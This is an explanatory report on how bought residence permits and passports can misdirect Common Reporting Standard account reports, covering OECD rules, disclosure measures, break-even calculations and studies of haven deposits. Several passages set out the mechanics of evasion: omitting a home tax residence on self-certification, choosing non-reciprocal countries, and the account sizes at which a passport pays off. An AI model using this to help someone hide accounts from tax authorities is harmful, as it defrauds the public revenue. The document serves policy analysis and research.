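# Residence-by-investment schemes and mandatory disclosure rules against avoidance of the Common Reporting Standard

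## How account reporting decides which country is told

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), banks and other financial institutions identify customers who are tax resident abroad, and tax authorities exchange details of those customers' accounts once a year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, developed the standard with the G20 countries in 2014. According to the OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025), 127 jurisdictions have begun to exchange data or have committed to do so soon. The term "jurisdictions" covers both countries and participating territories, such as Jersey, that run their own tax systems.

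A country that taxes its residents on their worldwide income needs to know about the accounts they hold elsewhere, and before the CRS it depended largely on the residents to tell it. The OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) reports that tax authorities exchanged data on over 171 million accounts, worth nearly EUR 13 trillion, in 2024. It also credits voluntary disclosure programmes and other offshore compliance work with over EUR 135 billion in tax, interest and penalties since countries began committing to the standard. That total covers everything such programmes raised over the period, so it does not isolate the effect of the CRS, but it gives an idea of how much some account holders stand to lose when their own tax authority learns of an account.

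### One account, from opening to exchange

Suppose a dentist lives and works in Country A and opens a savings account at a bank in Country B. The bank must obtain a self-certification from her, a signed statement of every country in which she is tax resident. The OECD's *International Standards for Automatic Exchange of Information in Tax Matters*, which contains the 2023 amendments to the standard and its official commentary, requires the form to give her name, home address, date of birth, every country of tax residence, and a taxpayer identification number for each of those countries to which the bank has to report. The bank may fill in most of this from its own records before she sees it, but she must supply her tax residence herself.

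There are few other formalities. A voice recording or a digital record of the customer's agreement can replace a signature. The OECD's *CRS-related Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) allows a bank to ask a yes/no question about whether the country where she is opening the account is her only tax residence. If she answers yes, the bank need not ask anything further on the form.

Next the bank compares her answer with the information it collected when it opened the account, including the identity documents that anti-money-laundering law requires. If she put Country A on the form and her address on file is also there, the bank has nothing to query. In its answers to banks, the OECD says they need not give tax advice or carry out a legal analysis, and may rely on the customer's statement unless they know, or have reason to know, that it is wrong.

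The following year the bank reports to its own tax authority, in Country B. The OECD's *Standard for Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information in Tax Matters* (2017) lists what the report contains: the identifying details from the form, the account number, the balance at the end of the year and, for a savings account, the interest. For an account that holds securities, the bank adds dividends, other income and the proceeds of sales. Country B's tax authority then forwards the data to Country A's, provided that the two countries have an exchange agreement and Country B has put Country A on its published list of places it reports to. Country A can then check the dentist's tax return against the data. The bank has no contact with Country A, and its only part in choosing where the data goes is to accept the dentist's answer.

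### Citizenship, the right to reside and tax residence

Citizenship, a right to reside and tax residence are different ties to a country, but people readily confuse them. A right to reside is permission to live in a country, whether or not the holder ever does. Tax residence makes a person liable to tax in a country as a resident, and each country defines it in its own law. Someone can be a citizen of one country, hold a permit to live in a second and be tax resident only in a third, in which case the third country receives the data under the CRS.

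Citizenship and tax residence sometimes coincide by law. The United States treats its citizens as tax resident wherever they live, so an American who lives and works in the United Kingdom can be tax resident in both countries (*IEIM402015*, a page of the international exchange manual published by HMRC, the UK tax authority). For most other nationalities, a bank can learn little from a passport about where its holder owes tax.

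A person can also have two tax residences for reasons unrelated to citizenship. Suppose the dentist keeps her home in Country A, where her husband and children live, but works in Country C for seven months of the year. Country C treats anyone who stays more than six months as a tax resident, while Country A still counts her as one because her home is there. If she names both countries on the form, the bank must treat the account as reportable to both, and each tax authority receives the data.

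When two countries both claim someone as a tax resident, tax treaties use tiebreaker rules to prefer one claim for the purposes of the treaty. For years, a customer with two tax residences could apply the tiebreaker and name only the preferred country on the self-certification form. The 2023 amendments to the Common Reporting Standard end this, and in the United Kingdom HMRC has required customers to declare every tax residence since 1 January 2026. British banks need not check whether holders of older accounts relied on a tiebreaker unless a customer's circumstances change. An older form that names only one country may therefore have been correct when a customer with two tax residences completed it, which makes it harder to recognise a missing country as a false statement.

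### Existing accounts and accounts in an entity's name

The dentist's account was new. When a country first applies the CRS, its banks already hold accounts for which nobody ever signed a self-certification, and for these the OECD's standard starts from the bank's own records. If an individual's accounts total no more than USD 1 million, the bank may look for a current home address that rests on documentary evidence and treat the customer as tax resident there. A bank that does not use the address has to search its electronic records for signs of a foreign tie, among them:

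- a mailing address or telephone number in another country
- a standing instruction to send money to an account there
- a power of attorney in favour of somebody who lives there

The bank must then treat the customer as tax resident in every country a sign points to, though the customer can usually rebut this with a self-certification and supporting documents. For accounts above USD 1 million, the bank must also search paper files where its database is incomplete and take into account what the customer's relationship manager actually knows.

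These rules rely more on the bank's evidence than the rules for new accounts do, and they can reveal a second country that the customer never mentioned. The OECD's guidance gives the example of a woman who spends half her time living and working in each of two countries and has a documented address in both. Her bank can ask her for a self-certification or report the account to both countries. But a bank that finds only one documented address may stop there.

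Companies, trusts and other entities need an extra step, because otherwise anybody could avoid a report by putting an account in a company's name. The bank first establishes where the entity is tax resident, then whether it is passive. Roughly, an entity is passive if it is not a financial institution and either gets at least half of its income from investments or keeps at least half of its assets in them, although the standard has further categories of both passive and non-passive entities. If the entity is passive, the bank must identify its controlling persons, the individuals who ultimately control it. In a company these are normally the people with controlling ownership. If there are none, they are whoever controls the company by other means or, failing that, the senior manager. In a trust they are the settlor who put in the assets, the trustees, any protector who supervises them, the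 beneficiaries, and anyone else with ultimate effective control.

If the dentist moved her savings into a holding company in Country E, the bank in Country B should still look through the company, identify her as its controlling person, and report her, with the company's details, for exchange with Country A. But to decide where she owes tax, and so which country should receive the report, the bank may again rely on a self-certification if the account is new. Either she or the company can sign it.

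The look-through also has limits. It does not apply to an active trading company, so the company's owners go unreported wherever they are tax resident. Banks need not review existing entity accounts of up to USD 250,000. For existing accounts of passive entities up to USD 1 million, they may use the information already on file. The OECD accepts that a bank does not have to report controlling persons if it holds only their names and had no duty to collect more.

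### When the declared residence is wrong

In the simple savings account example, suppose the dentist still lives in Country A but writes only "Country D" on the form. If her papers give the bank no reason to doubt her, it accepts the form and reports her balance and interest accurately and on time. Country B's tax authority sends the data to Country D, which may have no tax to collect on the account, and Country A receives nothing. If she had named Country B, where the bank is, her data would not have left that country.

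Every step after the first has worked. In a similar case, the OECD's *Preventing Abuse of Residence by Investment Schemes to Circumvent the CRS* (2018) describes the bank's misdirected report as made "in compliance with the CRS". Nothing in the exchange alerts Country A, because it receives no report of the account, just as it would receive none if its resident had no foreign account. Routine supervision may not help much either. According to the OECD's 2025 review, the Global Forum, the international body that reviews how countries apply the standard, rates 63% of the 108 jurisdictions it has assessed for effectiveness as "on track". Those ratings concern whether tax authorities make institutions follow the procedures and whether the exchanges run smoothly, so a jurisdiction could keep a good rating even if the procedures fail to catch a false declaration.

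The other entries on the form offer limited protection. The customer supplies a taxpayer number only for the countries she names, so if she leaves out Country A, she gives no number for it either. Under the 2023 amendments, banks must also tell the tax authority whether they hold a valid self-certification, which helps a country that receives the report judge its quality but doesn't help a country that receives none. The main obstacle to a false answer is the rest of the bank's file, since an identity document with an address in Country A would contradict it. Genuine official papers from another country are therefore useful to someone who wants to misstate her tax residence.

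### Investment schemes and the measures of 2018

A citizenship by investment (CBI) scheme grants nationality in return for an investment or a fee, and a residence by investment (RBI) scheme grants a temporary or permanent right of residence on similar terms. Both are legal, and the press calls them golden passports and golden visas. The OECD's 2018 consultation paper begins with the legitimate reasons for using them: visa-free travel, better schools and job prospects for the applicant's children, or the right to live in a politically stable country.

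A buyer who fills in the self-certification truthfully does not escape the CRS. The OECD points out that these schemes generally do not confer tax residence, and that where an RBI scheme does lead to it, the new tax residence does not by itself end the old one. The OECD's concern is that a passport, identity card or residence permit can make a false answer look plausible. A tax residence certificate, in which a tax authority confirms that a person is tax resident in its country, can do the same, because it does not rule out tax residence elsewhere.

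In *Now you see me, now you don't*, a report for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, Knobel and Heitmüller (2018) note that the group had been warning about the schemes since 2014, the year the standard was issued. In the Bari Declaration of 13 May 2017, G7 finance ministers asked the OECD to start discussing ways to deal with arrangements designed to circumvent CRS reporting and with opaque structures that shelter the real owners of assets (G7, 2017). They suggested using the OECD's earlier work on mandatory disclosure rules as a model. Such rules require taxpayers or their advisers to tell the tax authority about avoidance schemes. The OECD published a draft of such rules for the CRS on 11 December 2017.

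The OECD also ran a public disclosure facility through which people could report schemes for getting round the CRS. When it opened its consultation on investment schemes on 19 February 2018, it cited information from the facility and material circulating in the market as evidence of abuse. The consultation paper gave no count of tips or cases, so it shows that the OECD took the problem seriously, but not how common the problem was.

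On 8 March 2018, before the consultation had closed, the OECD approved its Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures. These oblige the people who design, sell or help with an arrangement to report it if it has certain features, called hallmarks. On 16 October that year, the OECD (2018) announced that it had analysed over 100 CBI and RBI schemes in countries committed to the CRS. It named those that potentially posed a high risk, broadly the ones that combine low tax on offshore assets with little need to be physically present. According to the OECD's *Residence citizenship by investment* page, banks must take that analysis into account when they check a customer's self-certification.

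## How a bought residence or passport misdirects a report

The OECD's consultation paper of February 2018 illustrates the misdirection with an invented man, X. He lives and owes tax in his home country. He gets residence status from a second country, the scheme country, by buying a property there for at least EUR 500,000 or renting one for at least EUR 40,000 a year. His bank is in a third country.

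The new status also makes X tax resident in the scheme country, but that country taxes him only on income that he earns there or brings in. It does not tax interest that he earns and keeps at a foreign bank. His home country can tax that interest, because he still lives there and remains its tax resident.

### Where the false statement enters

Nobody has to lie before X goes to the bank. The scheme country's immigration office deals with an applicant who has bought or rented a property. Its tax authority has X on record as a resident and issues a tax residence certificate, which is genuine and accurate in what it states. The home country's tax authority does not find out unless the scheme country tells it about the new resident. The OECD treats such notice as a reason to consider a scheme less risky, which suggests that giving notice is not standard practice.

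X then opens his account. He names the scheme country on the self-certification form and attaches the certificate, but makes a false statement by leaving out his home country. The bank sees a matching form and certificate, and neither his identity documents nor its customer checks show a connection to his home country.

The OECD assumes that the bank's customer checks turn up no sign that the customer lives elsewhere. This assumption matters a lot, because someone who works and raises a family in one country usually leaves traces of it in a bank's records, such as a telephone number, an employer or the source of the first deposit. A customer who uses a bought residence or passport to misdirect a report has to keep all of these out of the file, which is probably easier for a person who lives off investments than for one with a salary.

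The tax authority in the bank's country sees a correctly completed report on a resident of the scheme country. Most countries exchange CRS data under the *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*, which gives the authority nine months from the end of the year to pass the report on. The scheme country's tax authority then receives details of an account it cannot tax. X's home country does not receive the report, so it has nothing to check his tax return against.

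The holder of an older account may not have to sign anything. The OECD's other example concerns Y, whose bank is due to start reporting his account to his home country in 2018. In 2016 he applies for residence in the country where the bank is and buys a house there for at least EUR 500,000. He gives the bank his residence permit and the utility bills for the house. Because the account predates the CRS, the bank may rely on the documented address, so it concludes that Y is a local resident and sends no data abroad. The address is misleading because the rule requires a real, permanent home, and Y still lives in the country he came from.

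*Citizenship and Residency by Investment Schemes* (Knobel and Heitmüller, 2018) proposed a way to look for people like Y. Countries would publish the number of accounts held by local residents for every year since 2013, when nobody yet had a reason to pose as a local. A later increase might be a sign that foreigners were doing so, but it could also have ordinary causes, such as a growing population.

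### Who is still bound by the reporting rules

As the OECD points out, the papers do not take X out of the legal scope of reporting, so he still had to name his home country on the form. The bank's country has a narrower obligation, because the exchange agreement defines a reportable account as one that the bank has identified as reportable by following the CRS procedures. If the bank follows them properly and finds only the scheme country as his residence, the agreement's wording does not require the bank's country to send the home country anything. X has broken the rules, but his home country has no grounds for complaint against the bank or the bank's government.

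A tax authority that learns of the account in some other way does have a remedy. Once it has reason to believe that an error led to incorrect or incomplete reporting, it must notify its counterpart, which must then take whatever measures its own law allows.

### Four cases, and which of them are unlawful

X's omission is easy to confuse with other situations. In the table, "home" is the country where the customer lived before she bought her residence or passport.

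| Situation | What she tells the bank | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| She lives at home and is not tax resident in the scheme country | The scheme country is her only tax residence | No, the statement is false |
| She is tax resident in both countries | She names the scheme country and leaves out home | No, the statement is incomplete, unless she may still rely on a treaty tiebreaker |
| She shows a bought passport as evidence of where she lives | This varies | Showing the passport is lawful; using it to support a false or incomplete statement is not |
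| She has moved to the scheme country and is no longer tax resident at home | The scheme country is her only tax residence | Yes, and the report goes to the right place |

A false claim and an omission both break the duty to name every tax residence. Each country sets that duty and the penalties in its own law, so the consequences depend largely on where the bank is. If the customer also leaves the interest off her tax return at home, she commits a separate offence there, whatever she told the bank.

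X is tax resident in both countries. He is harder to catch than a customer who invents a residence, because the scheme country would confirm that his certificate is genuine. *Residence/Citizenship by investment schemes*, the OECD's guidance page for banks and the public, covers both kinds of customer when it describes somebody who does "not actually or not only" reside in the country that sold the papers.

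Whether the treaty tiebreaker permits the omission depends partly on where the bank is, because the 2023 amendments that end its use on the form take effect at different times in different countries. According to the OECD's 2025 review, 84 of 124 jurisdictions planned to start exchanging data under the amended rules in 2027, and the other 40 planned to start one to three years later. For some time, the same form may therefore be lawful at a bank in one country and incomplete at a bank in another. The tiebreaker only helps a customer if her treaty treats her as resident in the scheme country, and having a property there that she rarely visits may not be enough.

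A passport proves nationality, yet Knobel and Heitmüller include it among the documents that banks may accept as evidence of residence. They attribute this to the many countries that have no income tax and therefore no concept of tax residence. The CRS therefore relies on evidence of where a person lives, on the assumption that people generally owe tax there. That assumption is weak for a bought passport, since the holder may never have lived in the country that issued it.

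A real move is not avoidance, even if the customer moves to pay less tax. But she has to end her tax residence at home as well as begin a new one, and the OECD assumes that most people who want to get round the CRS would not change their lives that much. If her house and family stay in her old country, like those of the dentist who works in Country C, a form that names only the new country may be incomplete.

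### What the wrong country does with the report

Knobel and Heitmüller point out that it makes little sense to claim residence falsely in a country that fully taxes its residents' worldwide income, since the person could owe more tax as a result. A false claim is useful in a country that has no income tax or, like the one in X's example, does not tax foreign income that stays abroad. The tax authority there has no revenue to gain from reading the report it receives. An official who did read it might wonder why somebody with a large foreign account had left no other trace in the country. The exchange agreement would then oblige the authority to notify the country that sent the report, but that procedure does not require it to tell the customer's real home country.

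Some countries never receive a report. When a country joins the agreement, it states whether it wants to be listed in Annex A, which names the jurisdictions that "will send, but not receive" account data. The other members send no data to the countries on this list. The OECD's separate agreement for exchanging data on crypto-assets contains the same option.

Other countries want the data but cannot receive it yet because they have not shown that they can keep it confidential. The Swiss State Secretariat for International Finance's *Automatic exchange of information on financial accounts* (2025) calls these countries temporarily non-reciprocal and those that chose not to receive data permanently non-reciprocal. The Swiss Federal Tax Administration's *AEOI exchange of information with 101 countries* lists 27 countries that supplied data to Switzerland in one year and got none back. Of these,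 12 had chosen not to receive it and 14 did not yet meet the requirements on confidentiality and data security.

A person hiding money gets more secrecy by claiming to live in a country that has chosen not to receive data than in one that is only temporarily non-reciprocal. Knobel and Heitmüller explain that if the bank believes she lives in the first kind of country, she becomes non-reportable and the bank need not collect anything about her for CRS purposes. For the second kind, a Swiss bank must still collect her data and pass it to the Swiss tax authority, which holds it back until the country qualifies to receive it.

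Knobel and Heitmüller suspect that some countries choose not to receive data in order to make their passports and permits more attractive. They find the choice hard to explain otherwise, since a country could discard data it had no use for, and might one day want it for corruption or money-laundering cases. Another explanation is that a country has to pass an assessment of its data protection before it can receive anything, and one without an income tax has little reason to go to the trouble. The motive is therefore uncertain. The list of countries involved was also uncertain in 2018, because Knobel and Heitmüller inferred it from published exchange relationships, and they acknowledged that some countries on it might merely have been waiting for clearance. Costa Rica, which they listed as having chosen secrecy, appears in a later SIF record as temporarily non-reciprocal until September 2023.

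A country's reporting status can also differ from one partner to the next. For accounts held in 2023, HMRC's *International Exchange of Information Manual* told British banks to report customers who were tax resident in Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country that sells citizenship. For the same year, Singapore's tax authority, IRAS, removed Antigua and Barbuda from its *List of Reportable Jurisdictions*, so banks in Singapore no longer had to report its residents. Switzerland reclassified the country as temporarily non-reciprocal that September. If a customer falsely claimed to live in Antigua, the United Kingdom could therefore have sent her data to the wrong country, Switzerland could have stored it, or a bank in Singapore could have left it unreported.

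HMRC's list for reports due in 2026 includes several other countries that sell or have sold citizenship, among them Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, Malta and Cyprus. It omits, without explanation, the United Arab Emirates, the Bahamas, Bahrain, Dominica and Vanuatu. All five send data under the CRS, and the United Arab Emirates sent data to 81 partners in 2025. But a British bank that accepts a customer's claim to be tax resident only in Dubai has no CRS report to make about her.

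Residence in a country outside the CRS has a similar effect, but perhaps not for long. Knobel and Heitmüller found that most countries had their banks establish the tax residence of all foreign customers, including those from countries that had not joined, so that the banks would not have to repeat the work whenever another country joined. In some places the banks also give this data to the local tax authority, which keeps it until there is an agreement to exchange it. In 2018 Knobel and Heitmüller listed Paraguay as a non-participant that offered a residence permit for a bank deposit of USD 5,200. Paraguay has since committed to begin exchanges in 2027.

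### What a passport is worth to somebody hiding money

In May 2026, the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported citizenship prices from an index compiled by Global Citizen Solutions, a firm in the investment migration business. Five Eastern Caribbean countries (Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia) have agreed on a minimum investment of USD 200,000. Vanuatu and Nauru charge less than USD 150,000 and process an application in two to four months. Neither country taxes income, capital gains, wealth or inheritance.

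Suppose a woman in Germany has USD 5 million in a foreign account that earns 3% a year, or USD 150,000. If Germany taxes this at 26.375% (a flat 25% plus a surcharge of 5.5% of the tax), she owes about USD 39,560 a year. If a Caribbean passport hides the account from the German tax authority, the tax she avoids covers the passport's price in about five years. The table repeats the calculation for other accounts, and for a passport that costs USD 150,000.

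| Account | Tax avoided each year | Time to recover USD 200,000 | Time to recover USD 150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USD 1 million | USD 7,900 | 25 years | 19 years |
| USD 5 million | USD 39,560 | 5 years | 3 years 10 months |
| USD 20 million | USD 158,250 | 15 months | 11 months |

A passport costs the same whatever the size of the account, so the incentive to buy one is weak for somebody with USD 1 million and strong for somebody with USD 20 million. If the scheme instead required the woman with USD 5 million to rent a property for EUR 40,000 a year, an option X had in the OECD's example, the rent would use up roughly all the tax she avoided.

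This sum leaves out the tax on the hidden capital, which may be the larger part. If the USD 5 million is business income that she never declared, and the tax on it would have been 40%, she avoided USD 2 million before the account earned any interest. A report would lead the German tax authority to ask where the money came from, and preventing those questions could be worth ten times the price of the passport.

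It also leaves out the risk of being caught. Over ten years she avoids about USD 395,600 in tax on the interest, so she gains USD 195,600 after paying for the passport. Suppose that discovery after ten years would cost her all the unpaid tax plus a penalty of the same amount, about USD 791,300 in total. She then loses money on average if the chance of discovery over the ten years is above 25%. For the USD 20 million account the threshold is 44%. Interest on the unpaid tax and the possibility of prison would lower both thresholds. She could be caught through the bank, which may ask where she has filed tax returns, or through whoever sold her the papers, since the model disclosure rules can require a seller who markets such papers as a way to avoid reporting to tell the tax authority.

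The price is approximate because agents and lawyers charge fees on top of the minimum investment, and a buyer who invests in property may get some of the money back when she sells it. Many buyers would pay for a second passport for travel or security alone, so buying one is poor evidence of evasion. The economists Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska looked for better evidence in data on cross-border bank deposits.

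She may also have a cheaper way to hide the money. Knobel points out that the United States does not take part in the CRS, so banks there report nothing under it. The US does send some account data abroad under agreements linked to FATCA, its own law on foreign accounts, but this data does not identify the people behind a company that holds an account. Somebody who banks in the US through a company can therefore stay out of both systems without buying a passport. A US green card, which cost investors USD 500,000 in 2018, would be an odd way to hide money, because FATCA makes banks in other countries report green card holders to the US tax authority.

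## Evidence that investor citizenship is used to hide accounts

If people use bought passports to misdirect reports, more of the money in tax havens (places that offer bank secrecy and usually low taxes) should appear to belong to residents of the countries that sell the passports. In *Escaping the Exchange of Information*, Langenmayr and Zyska (2021) estimate that the haven deposits attributed to a country's residents grow by 47% to 55% after it opens a citizenship scheme, relative to those of countries without one. These figures come from the July 2021 working paper, and the estimates in the final version, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2023, may differ somewhat. Langenmayr and Zyska call their evidence "indirect" in both versions because they do not identify any individual evader.

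### Why a rich evader would buy a passport

Langenmayr and Zyska begin with a model of a person in a high-tax country who has capital income *y*, taxed at a rate *t*. She can hide it in a haven for a fee. If her tax authority catches her, she pays *F* times the tax she evaded. Her chance of being caught is *p* if the haven does not exchange information with her country and *q*, which is higher, if it does. A new citizenship costs *c* and brings the chance back down from *q* to *p*, because the haven's report goes to the wrong country. If she is going to evade tax anyway, the passport is worth buying when:

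*y* > *c* / ((*q* − *p*) × *F* × *t*)

Suppose a passport costs USD 100,000, the tax rate is 25%, and an evader who is caught pays one and a half times the tax. If information exchange raises the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, she gains from the passport once her capital income exceeds about USD 667,000 over the time she uses it. If exchange raises the chance only to 20%, she needs about USD 2.7 million. The fixed price favours large accounts, as in the break-even calculation for a Caribbean passport, so the model predicts that only the richest evaders buy one, and that nobody buys one for tax reasons where there is no information exchange to escape.

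The haven and the country selling passports also respond to each other in the model. When information exchange makes detection more likely, the haven cuts its fee by enough to keep the same number of customers, so the number of evaders doesn't change. The schemes cost the home country revenue by reducing the fines it can expect to collect. They also make the home country and the haven less likely to agree to exchange information at all, since part of the gain would go to the country selling passports.

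These results rest on the strong assumptions that people do not mind risk, want a second citizenship only for tax reasons, and regain all the secrecy they had before information exchange began. If a bank questioned a customer's self-certification, her chance of detection would be between *p* and *q*, which would raise the income at which a passport is worthwhile.

### What the deposit data cover

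The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) collects figures on how much money banks in one country hold for customers in another. Langenmayr and Zyska used its quarterly figures from 2010 to 2018 on deposits that non-bank customers from about 200 jurisdictions held in 30 countries. They classed ten of these countries as havens, including Switzerland, Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Jersey.

Langenmayr and Zyska studied the citizenship schemes that the OECD put on its high-risk list in 2018. Eight countries ran such schemes, but the deposit figures cover only six: Cyprus, Dominica, Grenada, Malta, St Lucia and Vanuatu. According to estimates that Langenmayr and Zyska collected, the two missing countries, Antigua and Barbuda and St Kitts and Nevis, had issued about 20,900 of the roughly 40,000 passports granted under all eight countries' schemes by 2018 or 2019, so the study leaves out about half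 of the buyers.

For each pair of countries, such as Malta and Switzerland, Langenmayr and Zyska measured how deposits changed after the first country opened a scheme or made an existing one much more attractive. They compared this with the change in pairs whose first country had no scheme. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between countries and of shocks that affect all of them at once. They also controlled for factors such as GDP, inflation, banking crises, corruption and income tax revenue.

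### How solid the estimate is

The table shows the main result and several checks. The percentages and 95% ranges follow from the coefficients and standard errors in the working paper.

| Comparison | Change in deposits | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits in havens, main estimate | +51% | +16% to +95% |
| Deposits outside havens | +3% | −19% to +32% |
| Havens on a stricter list | +39% | +3% to +87% |
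| Scheme countries compared only with other havens | +66% | +21% to +129% |
| Without estimates for missing deposit figures | +52% | +18% to +94% |
| Without Malta | +28% | +5% to +58% |
| Without Malta and Cyprus | +23% | −3% to +56% |
| Dominica, Grenada and St Lucia only | +26% | −1% to +61% |

The result does not depend on any one haven. When Langenmayr and Zyska dropped each of the ten in turn, the estimate stayed between 40% and 58%. They regard the figure for deposits outside havens as a fairly precise zero and a sign that ordinary foreign investment did not cause the rise. But the range for that figure reaches 32% and overlaps with the range for havens, so the contrast is weaker than it appears from the central figures.

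Excluding Malta has a larger effect, cutting the estimate by almost half. When both Malta and Cyprus are excluded, the range includes zero. Langenmayr and Zyska note that none of these estimates differs significantly from the others, but with only six scheme countries, the data would be unlikely to reveal a real difference. The evidence is therefore weakest for the cheap Caribbean passports that feature in most accounts of the problem, including Langenmayr and Zyska's own examples.

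The paper also tracks deposits in tax havens quarter by quarter for Cyprus, Malta, Dominica and Grenada, which had all opened or reformed their schemes by the end of 2014. In the two years beforehand, deposits from these countries moved in line with deposits from elsewhere, and over the next four years they rose. This makes it likely that something changed around the time of the schemes, but the rise is already significant in the first quarter, which is surprisingly early. Buyers in Malta had to set up an official residence a year before they could apply for citizenship, and countries did not begin exchanging data under the CRS until 2017. In one of the paper's own examples, a Frenchwoman feels safe with her account in the Cayman Islands until 2016. Some evaders may have planned ahead, and older agreements to exchange information on request already gave them a weaker reason to buy citizenship,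 but neither explains an immediate rise very well.

### How much money may be involved

Haven deposits from the six countries rose by about USD 9 billion, about a quarter of their combined GDP. In a summary for the blog Austaxpolicy, Langenmayr and Zyska say the hidden amount is probably larger. The data cover only ten of roughly 50 havens and leave out securities, accounts in the scheme countries themselves, and money held through companies elsewhere. But USD 9 billion is a minimum only if nearly all of it belongs to evaders. If some belongs to Maltese businesses, or to buyers who pay their taxes, the amount hidden in these ten havens is smaller.

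The sum is at least plausible. The six countries had issued about 17,000 to 23,000 passports. If one holder in ten used the passport to hide money, they would have to hide about USD 4 million to 5 million each to account for the whole increase. The break-even sum for a passport suggests that accounts of about that size are worth hiding.

USD 9 billion is less than 0.1% of the nearly EUR 13 trillion in accounts on which tax authorities exchanged data under the CRS in 2024. The comparison is rough, since the study covers bank deposits up to 2018 and the larger figure covers accounts of all kinds. If all USD 9 billion earned 3% a year and escaped tax at the German rate of 26.375%, the loss would be about USD 71 million a year. Tax on the hidden capital itself could add much more, but the deposit figures do not show whether that tax had been paid.

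### Other reasons for deposits to rise

The BIS figures are totals by the country that each bank records for its customer. They do not separate individuals from companies or identify a company's owner. If somebody in Malta owns a Panamanian company with a Swiss account, the money is counted under Panama. The total for a country with an investor scheme could therefore rise for several reasons other than evasion.

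Some buyers of citizenship might actually move to the country that grants it. Sociologist Kristin Surak spent nine years studying the trade in 19 countries and interviewed more than 500 people involved in it. She reports in *The Misuse of Citizenship and Residence by Investment* (2024) that buyers rarely migrate. They mostly want easier travel, a safeguard against trouble at home or new business opportunities. Cyprus was an exception, because many Russian buyers moved there or made it one of their bases. Yet the estimate stays at 51% when Langenmayr and Zyska leave out only Cyprus, so migration there does not explain it.

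Surak's findings are another reason not to treat every buyer as an evader. Langenmayr and Zyska accept this point in *Business with golden passports*, a press release from Langenmayr's university, KU Eichstätt-Ingolstadt.

Growth in ordinary business is harder to rule out. The economists control for GDP and the size of the financial sector, which should remove some of it, and their comparison with other havens should remove any trend that all havens share. But the estimate depends most on Malta, which is also a base for financial and online gambling companies. Their foreign deposits count in the same totals as those of individuals, so if their business grew faster than the controls capture, the estimate would be too high.

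The schemes also bring in money. Cyprus issued 2,657 passports between 2014 and 2019. At the full cost of about EUR 2.5 million each, these would have brought in about EUR 6.6 billion, or less if families shared one investment. Developers and funds that received this money could have kept part of it in Luxembourg or Switzerland. As with migration, leaving out Cyprus hardly changes the result, but smaller sums of this kind could have affected the other countries' figures.

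Finally, the evidence depends on how banks record their customers. A bank might use a customer's passport to decide her country for the BIS statistics, but her self-certification to decide where to send the tax report. A German who bought a Dominican passport and truthfully named Germany on the form would then add to the deposits attributed to Dominica without evading anything. Langenmayr and Zyska allowed for changes within each haven in each quarter, which removes the effect of any change in reporting practice that applies to all foreign customers there alike, but not errors that affect only people with bought passports. However, such errors should also raise deposits outside havens, unless the buyers bank mainly in havens.

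Evasion fits a rise confined to havens better than any one of these explanations alone. But several of them could be true at once, and the deposit data do not show how much of the 51% each accounts for.

### Residence permits and digital nomad visas

Langenmayr and Zyska ran the same test on six countries that had introduced or reformed high-risk residence schemes, including Panama, the Seychelles and the United Arab Emirates. They found no significant rise in haven deposits. Their explanation is that banks usually ask for a passport, so a customer who has bought only a residence permit still has to reveal her original nationality. This would make it harder for the OECD's hypothetical X, who buys residence rather than citizenship, to hide an account.

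The 2% estimate has a range from −27% to +43%, however, so residence schemes could still have had a sizeable effect. In the same test, these countries' deposits outside havens fell by about 24%, which the theory does not predict. This suggests that the method can pick up changes unrelated to the schemes.

By contrast, the political scientists Leo Ahrens, Lukas Hakelberg and Thomas Rixen found only weak evidence that evaders use citizenship schemes, according to Langenmayr and Zyska. EU Tax Observatory's *Tax evasion by individuals* explains that they compared deposits and portfolio investments from countries with risky schemes or lax rules on company ownership with those from other countries. They looked at more than forty citizenship and residence schemes together, and at money in twelve major financial markets instead of havens. They also compared the periods before and after 2014, regardless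 of when each scheme opened. This design would dilute the effect if only a few citizenship schemes attract evaders. But the disagreement also means that the finding depends on which schemes and destinations a researcher chooses.

Many countries now also offer digital nomad visas, which let foreigners live there temporarily while working entirely online for clients or an employer elsewhere. Casi, Mardan and Stage (2023), in *Citizenship/Residence by Investment and Digital Nomad Visas*, a discussion paper from the Norwegian School of Economics, compiled a dataset of these programmes and found more than 40 countries with such a visa, half of them tax havens. They worry mainly about legal avoidance by people who really do move around, but they believe the visas also create opportunities for evasion like those created by investment schemes.

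Their figures measure how many countries offer nomad visas, not how many people use them to misdirect account reports. A nomad visa is not a passport, so if Langenmayr and Zyska are right about why residence schemes show no effect, nomad visas should have the same weakness as those schemes. They may be more useful to someone who already has a second passport to show a bank and needs an address to go with it.

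More recent research mostly concerns the opportunity for abuse. Tax Justice Network's *indicator deep dive golden visas* (2026) assesses 141 jurisdictions and treats the risk as higher where lax rules on citizenship or residence coincide with weak taxes on personal income. In *Tax aspects of citizenship by investment*, Christians and Haslehner (2026) analyse how documents obtained through investment interact with self-certification and the residence rules in tax treaties. They conclude that these documents can obstruct the exchange of information and facilitate evasion, and call the link between legal identity and enforcement "understudied". Surak points out that people can also assemble a convincing set of residence documents through business visas and other routes that depend on wealth. A count of investor citizens alone would miss anyone who does this.

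### What the documented cases show

In August 2023, police in Singapore arrested ten people from the Chinese province of Fujian and seized or froze more than USD 2 billion in assets. Surak reports that, between them, the suspects had passports from Cambodia, Cyprus, Dominica, St Kitts, Turkey and Vanuatu, all of which have sold citizenship. They had obtained residence in Singapore by setting up businesses there.

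The case concerns organised crime and the laundering of large sums by people who had bought passports. To prove that one of them had used a passport as X used his papers, an investigator would need the self-certification form from the bank, evidence of where the customer really lived and a tax return that left out the account. Surak's description of the case includes none of these. A money launderer may want a new nationality to avoid a bank's questions about where the money came from, whether or not she cares which tax authority receives the report.

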